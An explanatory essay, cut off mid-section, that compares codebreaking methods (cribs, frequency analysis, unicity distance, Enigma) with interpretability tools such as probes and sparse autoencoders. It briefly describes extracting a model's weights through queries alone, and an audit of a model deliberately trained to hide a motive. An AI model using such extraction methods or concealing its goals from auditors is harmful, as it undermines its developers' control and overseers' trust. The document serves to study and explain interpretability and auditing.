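# What cryptanalytic methods such as cribs and known-plaintext attacks offer interpretability

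## Codebreaking and neural networks: what corresponds to what

Cryptanalysis is the work of reading secret messages without the key. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, arrives at its outputs. People in both fields try to work out the meaning of material that has structure but can't be read directly. Codebreakers often begin with a crib, a stretch of text whose meaning they already know or can guess, as British analysts did against the German Enigma machine in the Second World War. In what looks like a similar approach, interpretability researchers increasingly train and test their tools on networks or data for which they already know the right answer. How far the similarity goes depends on which part of a network one treats as the message and which part as the secret.

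### Plaintext, ciphertext and key

*Military Cryptanalytics, Part I* (Friedman and Callimahos, 1956), a training manual of the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains substitution with a cipher traditionally credited to Julius Caesar. The cipher replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so A becomes D and the word "cab" becomes FDE. The readable word is the plaintext, and FDE is the ciphertext. The manual distinguishes the general system, here shifting the alphabet, from the specific key, here the number three. Correspondents keep the system for years and change the key as often as they like. In a cipher machine, the mechanism implements the system, and the key is the setting that the operator gives it before typing a message.

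*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), which helped to found modern cryptography, states the same idea mathematically. It describes a cryptographic system as a family of reversible transformations Sₖ, one for each key k. The sender computes the ciphertext C = Sₖ(P) from the plaintext P, and a reader who has k reverses the transformation to recover P.

Diffie and Hellman sort attacks by what information the analyst has. They assume throughout that the analyst knows the general system, since anyone can learn it by studying a device.

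- In a ciphertext-only attack the analyst has nothing but ciphertext, plus general knowledge of the language: that E makes up about 13 percent of English letters, say, or that a letter probably opens with "Dear Sir".
- In a known-plaintext attack the analyst also has a substantial amount of matching plaintext. A company that encrypts a press release and later publishes it hands over such a pair.
- In a chosen-plaintext attack the analyst can submit any message and see its encrypted form. Diffie and Hellman suggest an approximation: send a competitor a proposal, which the competitor may then encipher for its own headquarters.

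A slightly harder cipher than Caesar's shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the correspondents scramble the alphabet, so that any letter may stand for any other. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. An analyst who intercepts only the three letters XMD can't tell what they mean, because, as Diffie and Hellman point out, they could be "now", "and", "the" or many other words. An analyst who learns that XMD means "the" can fill in T, H and E wherever X, M and D appear in other messages. An analyst who can choose the plaintext can submit the alphabet from A to Z and read the entire key from the reply.

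A crib is a guess at part of the plaintext, such as "Dear Sir". If the guess is right, an analyst who had only ciphertext now has a small known-plaintext pair. If it is wrong, it can lead the analyst to further wrong conclusions until a contradiction exposes the mistake.

### Weights, activations and features

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. These multipliers and constants are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets them automatically through small adjustments. It doesn't change the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers.

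A language model first splits its text into words and pieces of words, each with its own position. At every position, each layer produces an activation, which is a vector, or ordered list, of perhaps several thousand numbers. Unlike the weights, the activations change from text to text.

Researchers suppose that an activation carries features, but they have trouble saying exactly what a feature is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah gives the easy answer that a feature is a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in activation space. The standard examples are detectors for curves or cars in image models. Olah is dissatisfied with this definition because it excludes features that humans do not understand, and prefers to call features the independent units into which a representation can be split. Calling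 any function of the input a feature is too broad, since a "car and cat detector" would then be as much a feature as a car detector. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with some thirty contributors, still lists the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's open questions.

If features are directions, then an activation a is approximately a weighted sum, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, where each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength on this input. Under the superposition hypothesis, n can exceed the number of dimensions, provided that few features are active at once. For example, an activation with two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and it can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the arrow points along that feature's direction, which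 identifies it. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. If all three are rarely active together, the network loses little, but individual numbers in the activation respond to several unrelated features, which makes them harder to interpret.

Researchers often use three tools to study activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to predict whether some property is present; *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) describes it as a common way to show that a network represents a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent because it may or may not match a real feature. In steering, the researcher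 adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how its output changes.

Sharkey and colleagues define the goal of interpretability as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Some researchers split the network into parts and ask what each part does, while others start with a concept and look for the part that represents it.

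### Two places to put the secret

In the comparison with codebreaking, a network's weights can correspond to a cipher's key. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) makes this comparison. A cipher uses its key to turn plaintexts into ciphertexts, and a network uses its weights to turn inputs into outputs. Someone who can send inputs to a company's model and see the outputs, but cannot look inside, is in the same position as a cryptanalyst mounting a chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, but nobody designs networks to withstand them. Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights of networks with up to about 100,000 parameters using only queries.

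They also describe where the comparison is imperfect. Cryptographers may consider a cipher broken once they can tell its output from random noise, but model extraction succeeds only if it recovers the weights. A cipher must be reversible, whereas a network often takes in a whole image and returns a single probability, so many inputs share an output. The difference that caused them the most trouble in practice was that ciphers compute exactly, while networks compute with rounded decimals.

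A researcher who already has every weight can print out every activation and still have no idea what the numbers mean, but this way of drawing the comparison leaves that researcher nothing to find. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a puzzle based on this gap between having a network and understanding it. The trading firm published a complete network, including its weights, and challenged readers to work out what it did, though the puzzle's designers were not sure at the time that anyone could.

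The relation between concepts and activation patterns in a neural network is unknown. One can treat it as a code, with the activations as ciphertext and the concepts that the network represents as plaintext.

| | Weights as the key | Concepts in an unknown code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | An outsider who can only send queries | A researcher who has every weight |
| Plaintext | The input | The concepts the network represents at one layer and position |
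| Ciphertext | The output | The activation |
| Known at the start | The architecture | The architecture and the weights |
| To be found | The weights | Which activation pattern stands for which concept |
| Success | A copy that gives the same outputs | A reading that predicts or controls behaviour |
| Origin of the comparison | Carlini and colleagues | Step-by-step comparison of procedures |

The plaintext in the right-hand column is what the network represents, not the text that the researcher typed in. A sentence about Paris might lead a network to represent France, capital cities, travel, or merely the fact that the sentence is in English, and reading the sentence doesn't show which. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in plain words. Its researchers could not mark the descriptions right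 or wrong because they do not know what an activation encodes. Instead, they trained another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and counted a description as good if the rebuilt activation was close to the original. The descriptions still sometimes mention details that are not in the text.

With that caution, the three attack settings have counterparts in interpretability. Training a sparse autoencoder resembles a ciphertext-only attack, since it uses activations and a general assumption about their statistics. Training a probe resembles a known-plaintext attack, except that the labels describe the text and the researcher only supposes that the network represents the same property, so labels are closer to cribs than to captured plaintext. Writing pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and comparing their activations resembles a chosen-plaintext attack. Steering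 fits none of Diffie and Hellman's three settings. The closest equivalent would be sending a forged message in the enemy's own code and watching what the recipient does.

### Why a codebook and not a machine setting

Friedman and Callimahos distinguish ciphers, which usually work on single letters, from codes, which work on words, phrases and whole sentences, generally using a codebook. An analyst who finds the one setting a cipher machine used for a message can read the whole message, whereas a codebook has thousands of separate entries that the analyst has to recover one by one.

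The Japanese naval code JN-25 had a codebook of about 27,500 entries, and clerks disguised the code groups further by adding numbers from a second book. According to the NSA (2021), American analysts had recovered some 2,000 groups before August 1941, mostly numerals and stock phrases. British analysts had recovered about as many from other parts of the book, so sharing their results roughly doubled the number each side had. They still had too few to begin reading the underlying text.

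Swift, in *How the Germans Broke a U. S. Code*, reprints a German analyst's account of how such work begins. The target was B7, an American diplomatic code. One telegram from Berlin to Moscow opened with a note, in an older code the Germans had solved years before, that the same text had gone to Washington. Knowing American habits, the analysts expected the telegram to end with "Repeated to Moscow". It ended with the groups BIBOT GUDOR KOMYB. They already took BIBOT for a full stop, since it was one of the most common groups and often stood at the end of a section, so GUDOR had to be "repeated to" and KOMYB "Moscow". They could test this reading because no message should end with "repeated to", and none ended with GUDOR.

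The analysts then identified the code groups for Paris, London and Warsaw from other telegrams. Clerks had to spell Ankara with three groups, AN-KAR-A, because the codebook dated from about 1920, before the city became a capital. This gave the analysts the words "an" and "a", which showed them whether the next word began with a vowel or a consonant sound.

Interpretability with full access to the weights is piecemeal in the same way. A researcher identifies one feature, then another, and may know a good deal about some and nothing about the rest. No single number makes all of a network's activations readable. Analysts working on JN-25 had to strip off the added numbers before they could work out what a code group meant. Similarly, Olah argues that researchers must break activations into independently understandable pieces before they can give any piece a meaning.

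How much a codebreaker can infer from one entry about others depends on how the compilers arranged the codebook. Swift explains that in a one-part code the words and their code groups both run in order, so each identification narrows the possibilities for neighbouring groups. B7 was a two-part code, with its groups in no systematic order, so recovering one word gave no clue to the alphabetical place of any other. Networks may fall somewhere between. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that the arrangement of feature directions reflects how the features' meanings are related. That would give an interpreter some of the help that a one-part code gives a codebreaker, though nobody has a rule as dependable as alphabetical order.

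The comparison weakens at two points. First, code groups follow one another in a message, while the features in an activation are added together. The numbers that Japanese clerks added to code groups were also meaningless, whereas in superposition features are obscured by other features. The second and deeper difference is that somebody wrote the codebook. Friedman and Callimahos can insist that a cryptogram has only one valid solution, which two competent analysts working separately will reach, because there is a definite message behind it. They warn of amateurs who "correct" so many supposed errors that the text comes out as they hoped. People who interpret networks run the same risk without the safeguard of a single valid solution. In an experiment that Sharkey and colleagues recount, annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending on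 which collection of texts the examples came from.

### Comparisons that researchers have drawn themselves

Treating the weights as a key is an established idea that cryptographers have also taken up. *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, a post on Schneier on Security, points to work in which Adi Shamir, co-inventor of the RSA cryptosystem, and others adapt a standard technique for attacking ciphers to extract weights. According to the post, the result is much more theoretical than practical. The general idea is older, since Diffie and Hellman had already described cryptanalysis as system identification, the task of working out an unknown system from its inputs and outputs.

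*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) draws a different link, between reading activations and the difficulty of breaking ciphers. It considers a network that learns to compute gˣ mod p, the remainder when a fixed number g raised to the power x is divided by p. Recovering x from this remainder is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for large numbers. If the network's final layer keeps only the information needed for the answer, any efficient method for reading x from that layer would also solve the discrete logarithm problem. So if the assumption holds, no efficient decoder can work on every network. However, this task was picked for its difficulty, and there is no comparable reason for the inputs to a network trained on ordinary text to be unrecoverable.

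Olah's analogy for interpretability comes from software. The weights correspond to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, activations to the contents of memory, and features to variables whose names have been lost. The comparison with a codebook and the pairings of sparse autoencoders, probes and steering with particular kinds of attack come instead from comparing the work of bookbreakers with that of interpretability researchers. *Cryptanalysis as Epistemology*, a LessWrong essay, comes close to the codebook comparison by distinguishing known-cipher work, which it likens to estimating parameters, from the harder case in which the analyst must find regularities without knowing the cipher.

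### Leverage and calibration

A known answer can help an analyst in two ways. One is leverage, where the answer helps the analyst read the target itself. The Germans expected the words "Repeated to Moscow" in a telegram they wanted to read. Those words gave them two entries in the B7 codebook, and those entries led to more. Labelled examples provide leverage for a probe, because the probe is trained on activations from the network under study and then reads further activations from it.

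Researchers can also test an interpretability method on a different network for which they already know the answer. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers who set a small network's weights by hand, so that they know exactly how it computes its output, and then check whether the method finds that explanation. This calibrates the method by measuring how often it is right, but it doesn't show what any other network represents. Anthropic tested its plain-language descriptions in this way on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. An investigation counted as a success only if the auditor, automated or human, named that motive. Auditors with the descriptions succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent without them.

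The two uses fail in different ways. Leverage fails when the supposed answer is wrong. If GUDOR had meant something else, the city names would also have been wrong, and the analysts would have had to notice that later telegrams made no sense. Calibration can fail even when the answer is certain, because the test object may be easier than the target or differ from it in a way that affects the tool. A researcher who trains a probe on labelled activations and tests it on others held back avoids part of this problem, because both sets come from the same network. Any mistakes in the labels still affect the test, and it covers only the kinds of text the researcher collected.

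Teachers of cryptanalysis have long known that practice problems can mislead. Friedman and Callimahos tell their students that they deliberately altered many of the example messages so that the principles stand out more clearly than they ever do in practical work. A student who solves those messages has learned a method but still has to find out how well it works on real traffic.

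## Reading a network with no known answers

Codebreakers could solve many older ciphers from ciphertext alone. The reason their method worked determines whether researchers who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on unlabelled activations can expect similar success.

### Letter frequencies

The Arab scholar al-Kindi wrote the earliest known account of frequency analysis in the ninth century. The method works against simple substitution ciphers because they preserve the frequencies of the letters they replace. If every E becomes X, then X is exactly as common in the ciphertext as E was in the plaintext.

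Suppose someone enciphers a passage of a few hundred letters from Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Gold-Bug". In the ciphertext, the most common letter is I, the most common pair is XL and the most common triplet is XLI. In English these would be "e", "th" and "the", so the analyst tries t for X, h for L and e for I. The next most common ciphertext letter is E, which probably stands for a. With these four letters filled in, parts of words appear. "Rtate" is probably "state", "heVe" is probably "here", and "atthattMZe" looks like "at that time". Each guess supplies new letters, which complete other words. A wrong guess sooner or later produces strings that can't be English, and the analyst has to undo it.

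Counting letters is only the first step. Most of the solution comes from knowing which letters can appear next to each other in English, which is also statistical knowledge.

### How much ciphertext is enough

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), used the information theory he had recently founded to calculate how much ciphertext an analyst needs before only one solution makes sense. Every key turns the ciphertext into some string of letters. Nearly all wrong keys give gibberish, but with a short message a few will give readable English by luck. The unicity distance is roughly the length at which such luck runs out:

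U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the entropy of the key, which is the logarithm of the number of keys if all are equally likely. D is the redundancy of the language, which is how much less information each letter carries than it could.

Simple substitution has 26! possible keys, and log₂(26!) is about 88 bits. A letter from an alphabet of 26 could carry 4.7 bits, but in English text it carries only about 1.5, so the redundancy is 3.2 bits per letter. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters. Each extra letter of ciphertext rules out about eight in nine of the wrong keys that still give readable text. After 20 letters, about 20 million keys remain, though many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. After 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key remains is about one in a trillion.

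Shannon's summary gives about 30 letters, partly because it mistakenly puts the decimal logarithm of 26! at about 20 instead of about 27. A preface to an earlier version of the work, hosted by the cryptologists' association IACR, points out the error. His more careful estimate allows for the letters missing from short messages and comes to about 27 letters. This agreed with experience, in which a 30-letter cryptogram nearly always had one solution and it was usually easy to find several for a 20-letter one.

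The formula also shows when the attack must fail. In an artificial language where every letter is equally likely and independent of the ones before it, D is zero. Every key then gives an equally plausible message, and more ciphertext doesn't help. Shannon used the unicity distance to judge claimed solutions, such as those to the ciphers that enthusiasts had found in Shakespeare. A solution that works for much more text than the unicity distance is trustworthy, and one based on less is highly suspicious. But the distance only measures how much text is needed for a single answer to exist. It assumes an analyst with unlimited time, so finding that answer may still be impractical.

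### The sparse autoencoder's version

An SAE's ciphertext is a large collection of activations, and its general knowledge is the assumption that few features are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns an activation a into a list of strengths z, one for each latent, by multiplying it by a table of weights, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the latents' directions d:

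â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise, on average over many activations,

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction penalizes inaccuracy. The sum of the strengths, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher sets, penalizes using too many latents. The directions are usually fixed at length one, because otherwise training could avoid the second penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some newer designs drop the second penalty and limit the number of active latents directly.

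This procedure starts with less information than frequency analysis does. A codebreaker can use a table of English letter frequencies to infer that a very common symbol stands for E, but no such table exists for a language model's features. An SAE can at best separate the features from one another, and someone still has to name each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

### Why accurate reconstruction is not enough

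Suppose a dictionary rebuilds every activation perfectly. With the directions as the columns of a matrix D, this means a = Dz. Now take any invertible matrix R. Since R and its inverse cancel,

a = Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

so the dictionary DR, with strengths R⁻¹z, rebuilds every activation just as perfectly. There are infinitely many choices of R, and the reconstruction error is zero for all of them.

The sparsity penalty can distinguish between dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the true features point along the two axes, and only one feature is active at a time. The activation (3, 0) is then three units of the first feature. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees also rebuilds it exactly, but needs 2.12 units of each of its two directions. Its total strength is 4.24 instead of 3, so its loss is higher. If both features were always active,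 with strengths scattered in a round Gaussian cloud, rotating the dictionary would change neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty. That case corresponds to Shannon's language of equally likely letters, which has no pattern for the analyst to exploit.

Superposition adds another ambiguity, because even when the dictionary is known, different combinations of its directions can produce the same activation. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same activation. The first set has a total strength of 1 and the second has 4, so a preference for sparsity again selects the first, simpler reading.

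Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, sparsity is enough to recover a network's features without known answers. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) summarises the conditions. The activation must be a linear function of the features, at most K of the N features may be active at once, and the number of dimensions M must exceed a constant times K log(N/K). If the dictionary is known, an analyst can then recover the features' strengths with high probability. In interpretability the dictionary is unknown, but further results show that sparse coding can still identify the features, up to their order and scale. Neither ambiguity matters much, since the numbering of latents is arbitrary.

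Collecting more activations can't help a network meet the condition on M, because M is the size of each activation, which the network's designers fixed. Shannon's unicity distance is different because it counts letters of ciphertext, and an analyst who has too few can wait for more. Researchers also can't check the condition on M for a real language model, because they don't know how many features it has or how many are active at a time. Linearity is uncertain too. The theorem Klindt and colleagues cite for it concerns networks trained to classify, and it assumes as many dimensions as features, which rules out the kind of superposition that SAEs are meant to undo.

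Training also may not find the answer, even when it is unique. Finding the sparsest strengths is computationally hard in general, and an SAE replaces that search with a single pass through a simple encoder. Klindt and colleagues report a proof that such an encoder can't achieve the best possible recovery, and suggest this as one reason SAEs don't always find the same features.

### A test with 3,200 known features

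Korznikov and colleagues tested how often SAEs find the right dictionary by generating data from a dictionary they already knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. Earlier tests of this kind had typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes the problem easier. They matched the SAEs' settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

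The test compared four designs that enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one activation can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

In one setting, every feature appeared equally often, in 0.625 percent of activations. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for instance, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the true direction for only 3 of the 3,200 features. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Yet these three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, which Korznikov and colleagues say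 researchers would usually consider reasonably strong.

TopK found nearly all of the answer in the same kind of data, so the other designs didn't fail because the data lacked it. This wasn't certain beforehand, because with 20 active features out of 3,200, K log(N/K) is about 101 (using natural logarithms and ignoring the unknown constant), and the test supplied 100 dimensions. The other designs' failure resembles that of an analyst who has enough ciphertext but still settles on a wrong key. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative dictionaries.

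The other setting was more realistic, with features ranging from very rare (about 3 in a million activations) to fairly common (about 6 in 100). All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. Leaving out a rare feature adds little to the average reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to represent it. Codebreakers also begin with the common letters, but they then use those to work out the rare ones from context, a step that has no equivalent in an SAE.

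The artificial data contain no noise, so the true dictionary with the right strengths would explain all of the variance, and an explained variance of 71 percent was itself a sign that something was wrong. But with a real network, nobody knows what score the true dictionary would get. The features in this test were also active independently of one another, unlike real ones, but the four designs kept roughly the same order when Korznikov and colleagues reran them on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features.

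### Random dictionaries on real models

For real language models there is no list of true features to compare with, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether these measures can tell a learned dictionary from a largely random one. They trained ordinary SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, alongside three deliberately handicapped versions:

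- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most relevant latent, on tasks such as identifying the language of a text. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

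| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe 200 latents from each SAE and another use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The predictions were right 90 percent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 percent for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, but about 30 percent of its latents still scored above 70 percent. Some latents from the handicapped versions had sensible descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

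The evidence that the baselines match trained SAEs is more mixed than Korznikov and colleagues conclude. Their headline figures use the best baseline on each measure, but no single baseline does well on all of them. In 30 comparisons between trained and frozen versions, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction every time, at probing 21 times and at editing 20 times, even though having only three runs per version weakens the test.

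An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because the editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others alone. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.53 for the trained SAE. Similar scores on that model are therefore weak evidence that the two dictionaries work equally well. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where editing does work, freezing the directions removed most of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing.

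The soft-frozen version, which did best overall, is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its latents starting close enough to a given feature to reach it is practically zero, since random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. But the latents still have room to learn substantially. A latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

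The probing result is harder to explain away. The best single latent in an SAE with completely random directions did almost as well as the best one in a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a given concept by chance. Shannon's short cryptograms have the same problem, because with enough keys to try, some wrong keys will produce English. A researcher who searches a large dictionary for a latent that tracks a concept will probably find one whether or not the SAE has learned anything about that concept.

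TopK's success with artificial data didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B either. Its frozen versions stayed competitive with the trained one, as they did for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gaps.

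### Whether repeated runs agree

Friedman and Callimahos expected two competent cryptanalysts, working separately, to reach the same solution. Researchers can test SAEs similarly by training several on the same activations with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights. If the SAEs learn different latents, training hasn't produced a unique answer. Matching latents could still be wrong, since every run could have the same error.

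Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 percent of latents were shared across seeds in SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B. They saw disagreement across seeds in three language models and with several SAE designs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on the small language model GPT-2 and counted how often each latent from one run had a close match in the others. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. This result is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but it comes from a different model and much smaller dictionaries.

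The unstable latents mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing a random set of stable latents damaged them far more than removing four times as many unstable latents, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments.

With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at around 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Gerasimov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the algebra of rotated dictionaries. Individual unstable latents differ from run to run, but as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space, as if each run used different axes for the same region. To test whether this could happen, they made artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined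 to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the runs found roughly the same plane. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

Reproducibility detects something that plausible descriptions miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few latents were stable, yet automated descriptions of them could still score highly.

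Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the amount of training data also matters. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as the same only if its encoder weights and its direction both matched those of one reference latent, with similarities above 0.7.

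| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents matched | ReLU latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures are for Gemma-2-2B. "ReLU" is the standard design, which penalizes total strength. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, when most latents still had no strict match. Looser matches could be misleading. In one moderately similar pair, the small-data latent responded to medical vocabulary and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code. The percentages measure agreement with one large run, which may be wrong, so they don't show how many latents correspond to real features.

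Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge on the same latents, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique. More data alone can't make the solution unique, much as extra ciphertext doesn't help when the language has no redundancy. The 8 percent plateau in GPT-2 suggests that the solution isn't unique for at least part of the dictionary.

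A more stable design can also be less accurate. On GPT-2, the standard ReLU design had almost no unstable latents, but it reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK. TopK recovered known features from artificial data far better than the other designs, but it is among the less reproducible designs on real models.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not as a complete and universal list of the features a model uses. On this view, it isn't a problem that two runs produce different dictionaries, because both can be useful, just as two maps with grid lines at different angles can both guide a traveller.

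Some of the evidence supports this. In GPT-2, the latents that vary most between runs matter least for prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations nearly as well.

Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers generally use one latent at a time, labeling it, steering with it, or citing it as evidence that the model represents some concept. If only groups of latents mean anything, the label on any one of them may be an accident of the training run. Their tests on small groups also give little support to the idea that meaning lies in groups. A classifier given the five most relevant latents did only 3 to 8 percent better with a trained SAE than with the best frozen version.

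Whether a latent reappears when an SAE is retrained matters more for some uses than others. A researcher who uses an SAE to suggest hypotheses, and then tests them by other means, loses little if another run would have suggested different ones. The same is true of someone who wants to change a model's output and can measure whether the change worked. But a claim about the model itself, such as that it has a feature for deception, is weak if the latent disappears when someone retrains the SAE. A probe trained on labelled examples would at least test for that property directly. For claims about individual latents, Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking that the latent reappears in other runs.

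## Cribs and decoders trained on known content

Enigma changed its substitution with every letter, so codebreakers couldn't solve it by counting letters. Instead, they guessed part of a message and used the guess to find the machine's setting. Researchers who train decoders on activations from labelled text also start from known content. But a wrong reading of a network often doesn't lead to a contradiction the way a wrong guess about Enigma usually did.

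### From a guessed phrase to a machine setting

When an Enigma operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped letters in pairs, then through three rotating wheels to a reflector. The reflector sent the current back through the wheels and plugboard by another route to light a lamp showing the letter to send. The German army and air force picked three wheels from a set of five, which gave 60 wheel orders, each with 26³ = 17,576 positions. Each of these settings could be combined with about 150 trillion plugboard arrangements.

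The reflector made encryption work both ways, so if A became W at some position, W would have become A there. It also prevented any letter from becoming itself.

*The US 6812 Bombe Report 1944* (6812th Signal Security Detachment, 1945) describes the crib attack on Enigma. It comes from an American unit that found 425 Enigma keys in the last fifteen months of the war in Europe. Analysts first guessed part of a message from the habits of German operators, one of whom regularly sent "Quiet night" from North Africa. They wrote this crib under the ciphertext and slid it along one letter at a time. They could rule out any position where a letter of the crib fell under the same letter of ciphertext.

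A random ciphertext letter differs from the crib letter below it with probability 25/26, so a 16-letter crib survives at a random wrong position with probability (25/26)¹⁶, or about 53 percent. A 100-letter message has 85 possible positions for the crib, and about 45 wrong ones survive along with the right one. Longer cribs survive at fewer wrong positions. The 25-letter *Keine besonderen Ereignisse* ("nothing to report") survives at about 38 percent of them. The filter takes almost no work and never rejects a correct crib in its correct place, but it leaves far too many candidates.

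The next test uses the links between letters. Suppose the crib is ATTACKATDAWN, in English for convenience:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crib | A | T | T | A | C | K | A | T | D | A | W | N |
| Ciphertext | W | S | N | P | N | L | K | L | S | T | C | S |

Four of these pairs form a loop: A–T at position 10, T–L at 8, L–K at 6 and K–A at 7. The analyst picks a wheel order and starting position to test, and assumes that the plugboard pairs A with Y. The wiring of the wheels is known, so the analyst can look up what they turn Y into at position 10, say R. The lamp showed T, so the plugboard must pair T with R. At position 8 the wheels turn R into, say, M, so L must pair with M. At position 6 they turn M into, say, V, so K must pair with V. At position 7 they turn V into, say, B, so A must pair with B.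 But A is already paired with Y and can't have two partners, so the assumption was wrong.

If all 26 possible partners for A fail like this, the wheel setting is wrong, and the analyst can reject it without checking the 150 trillion plugboard arrangements.

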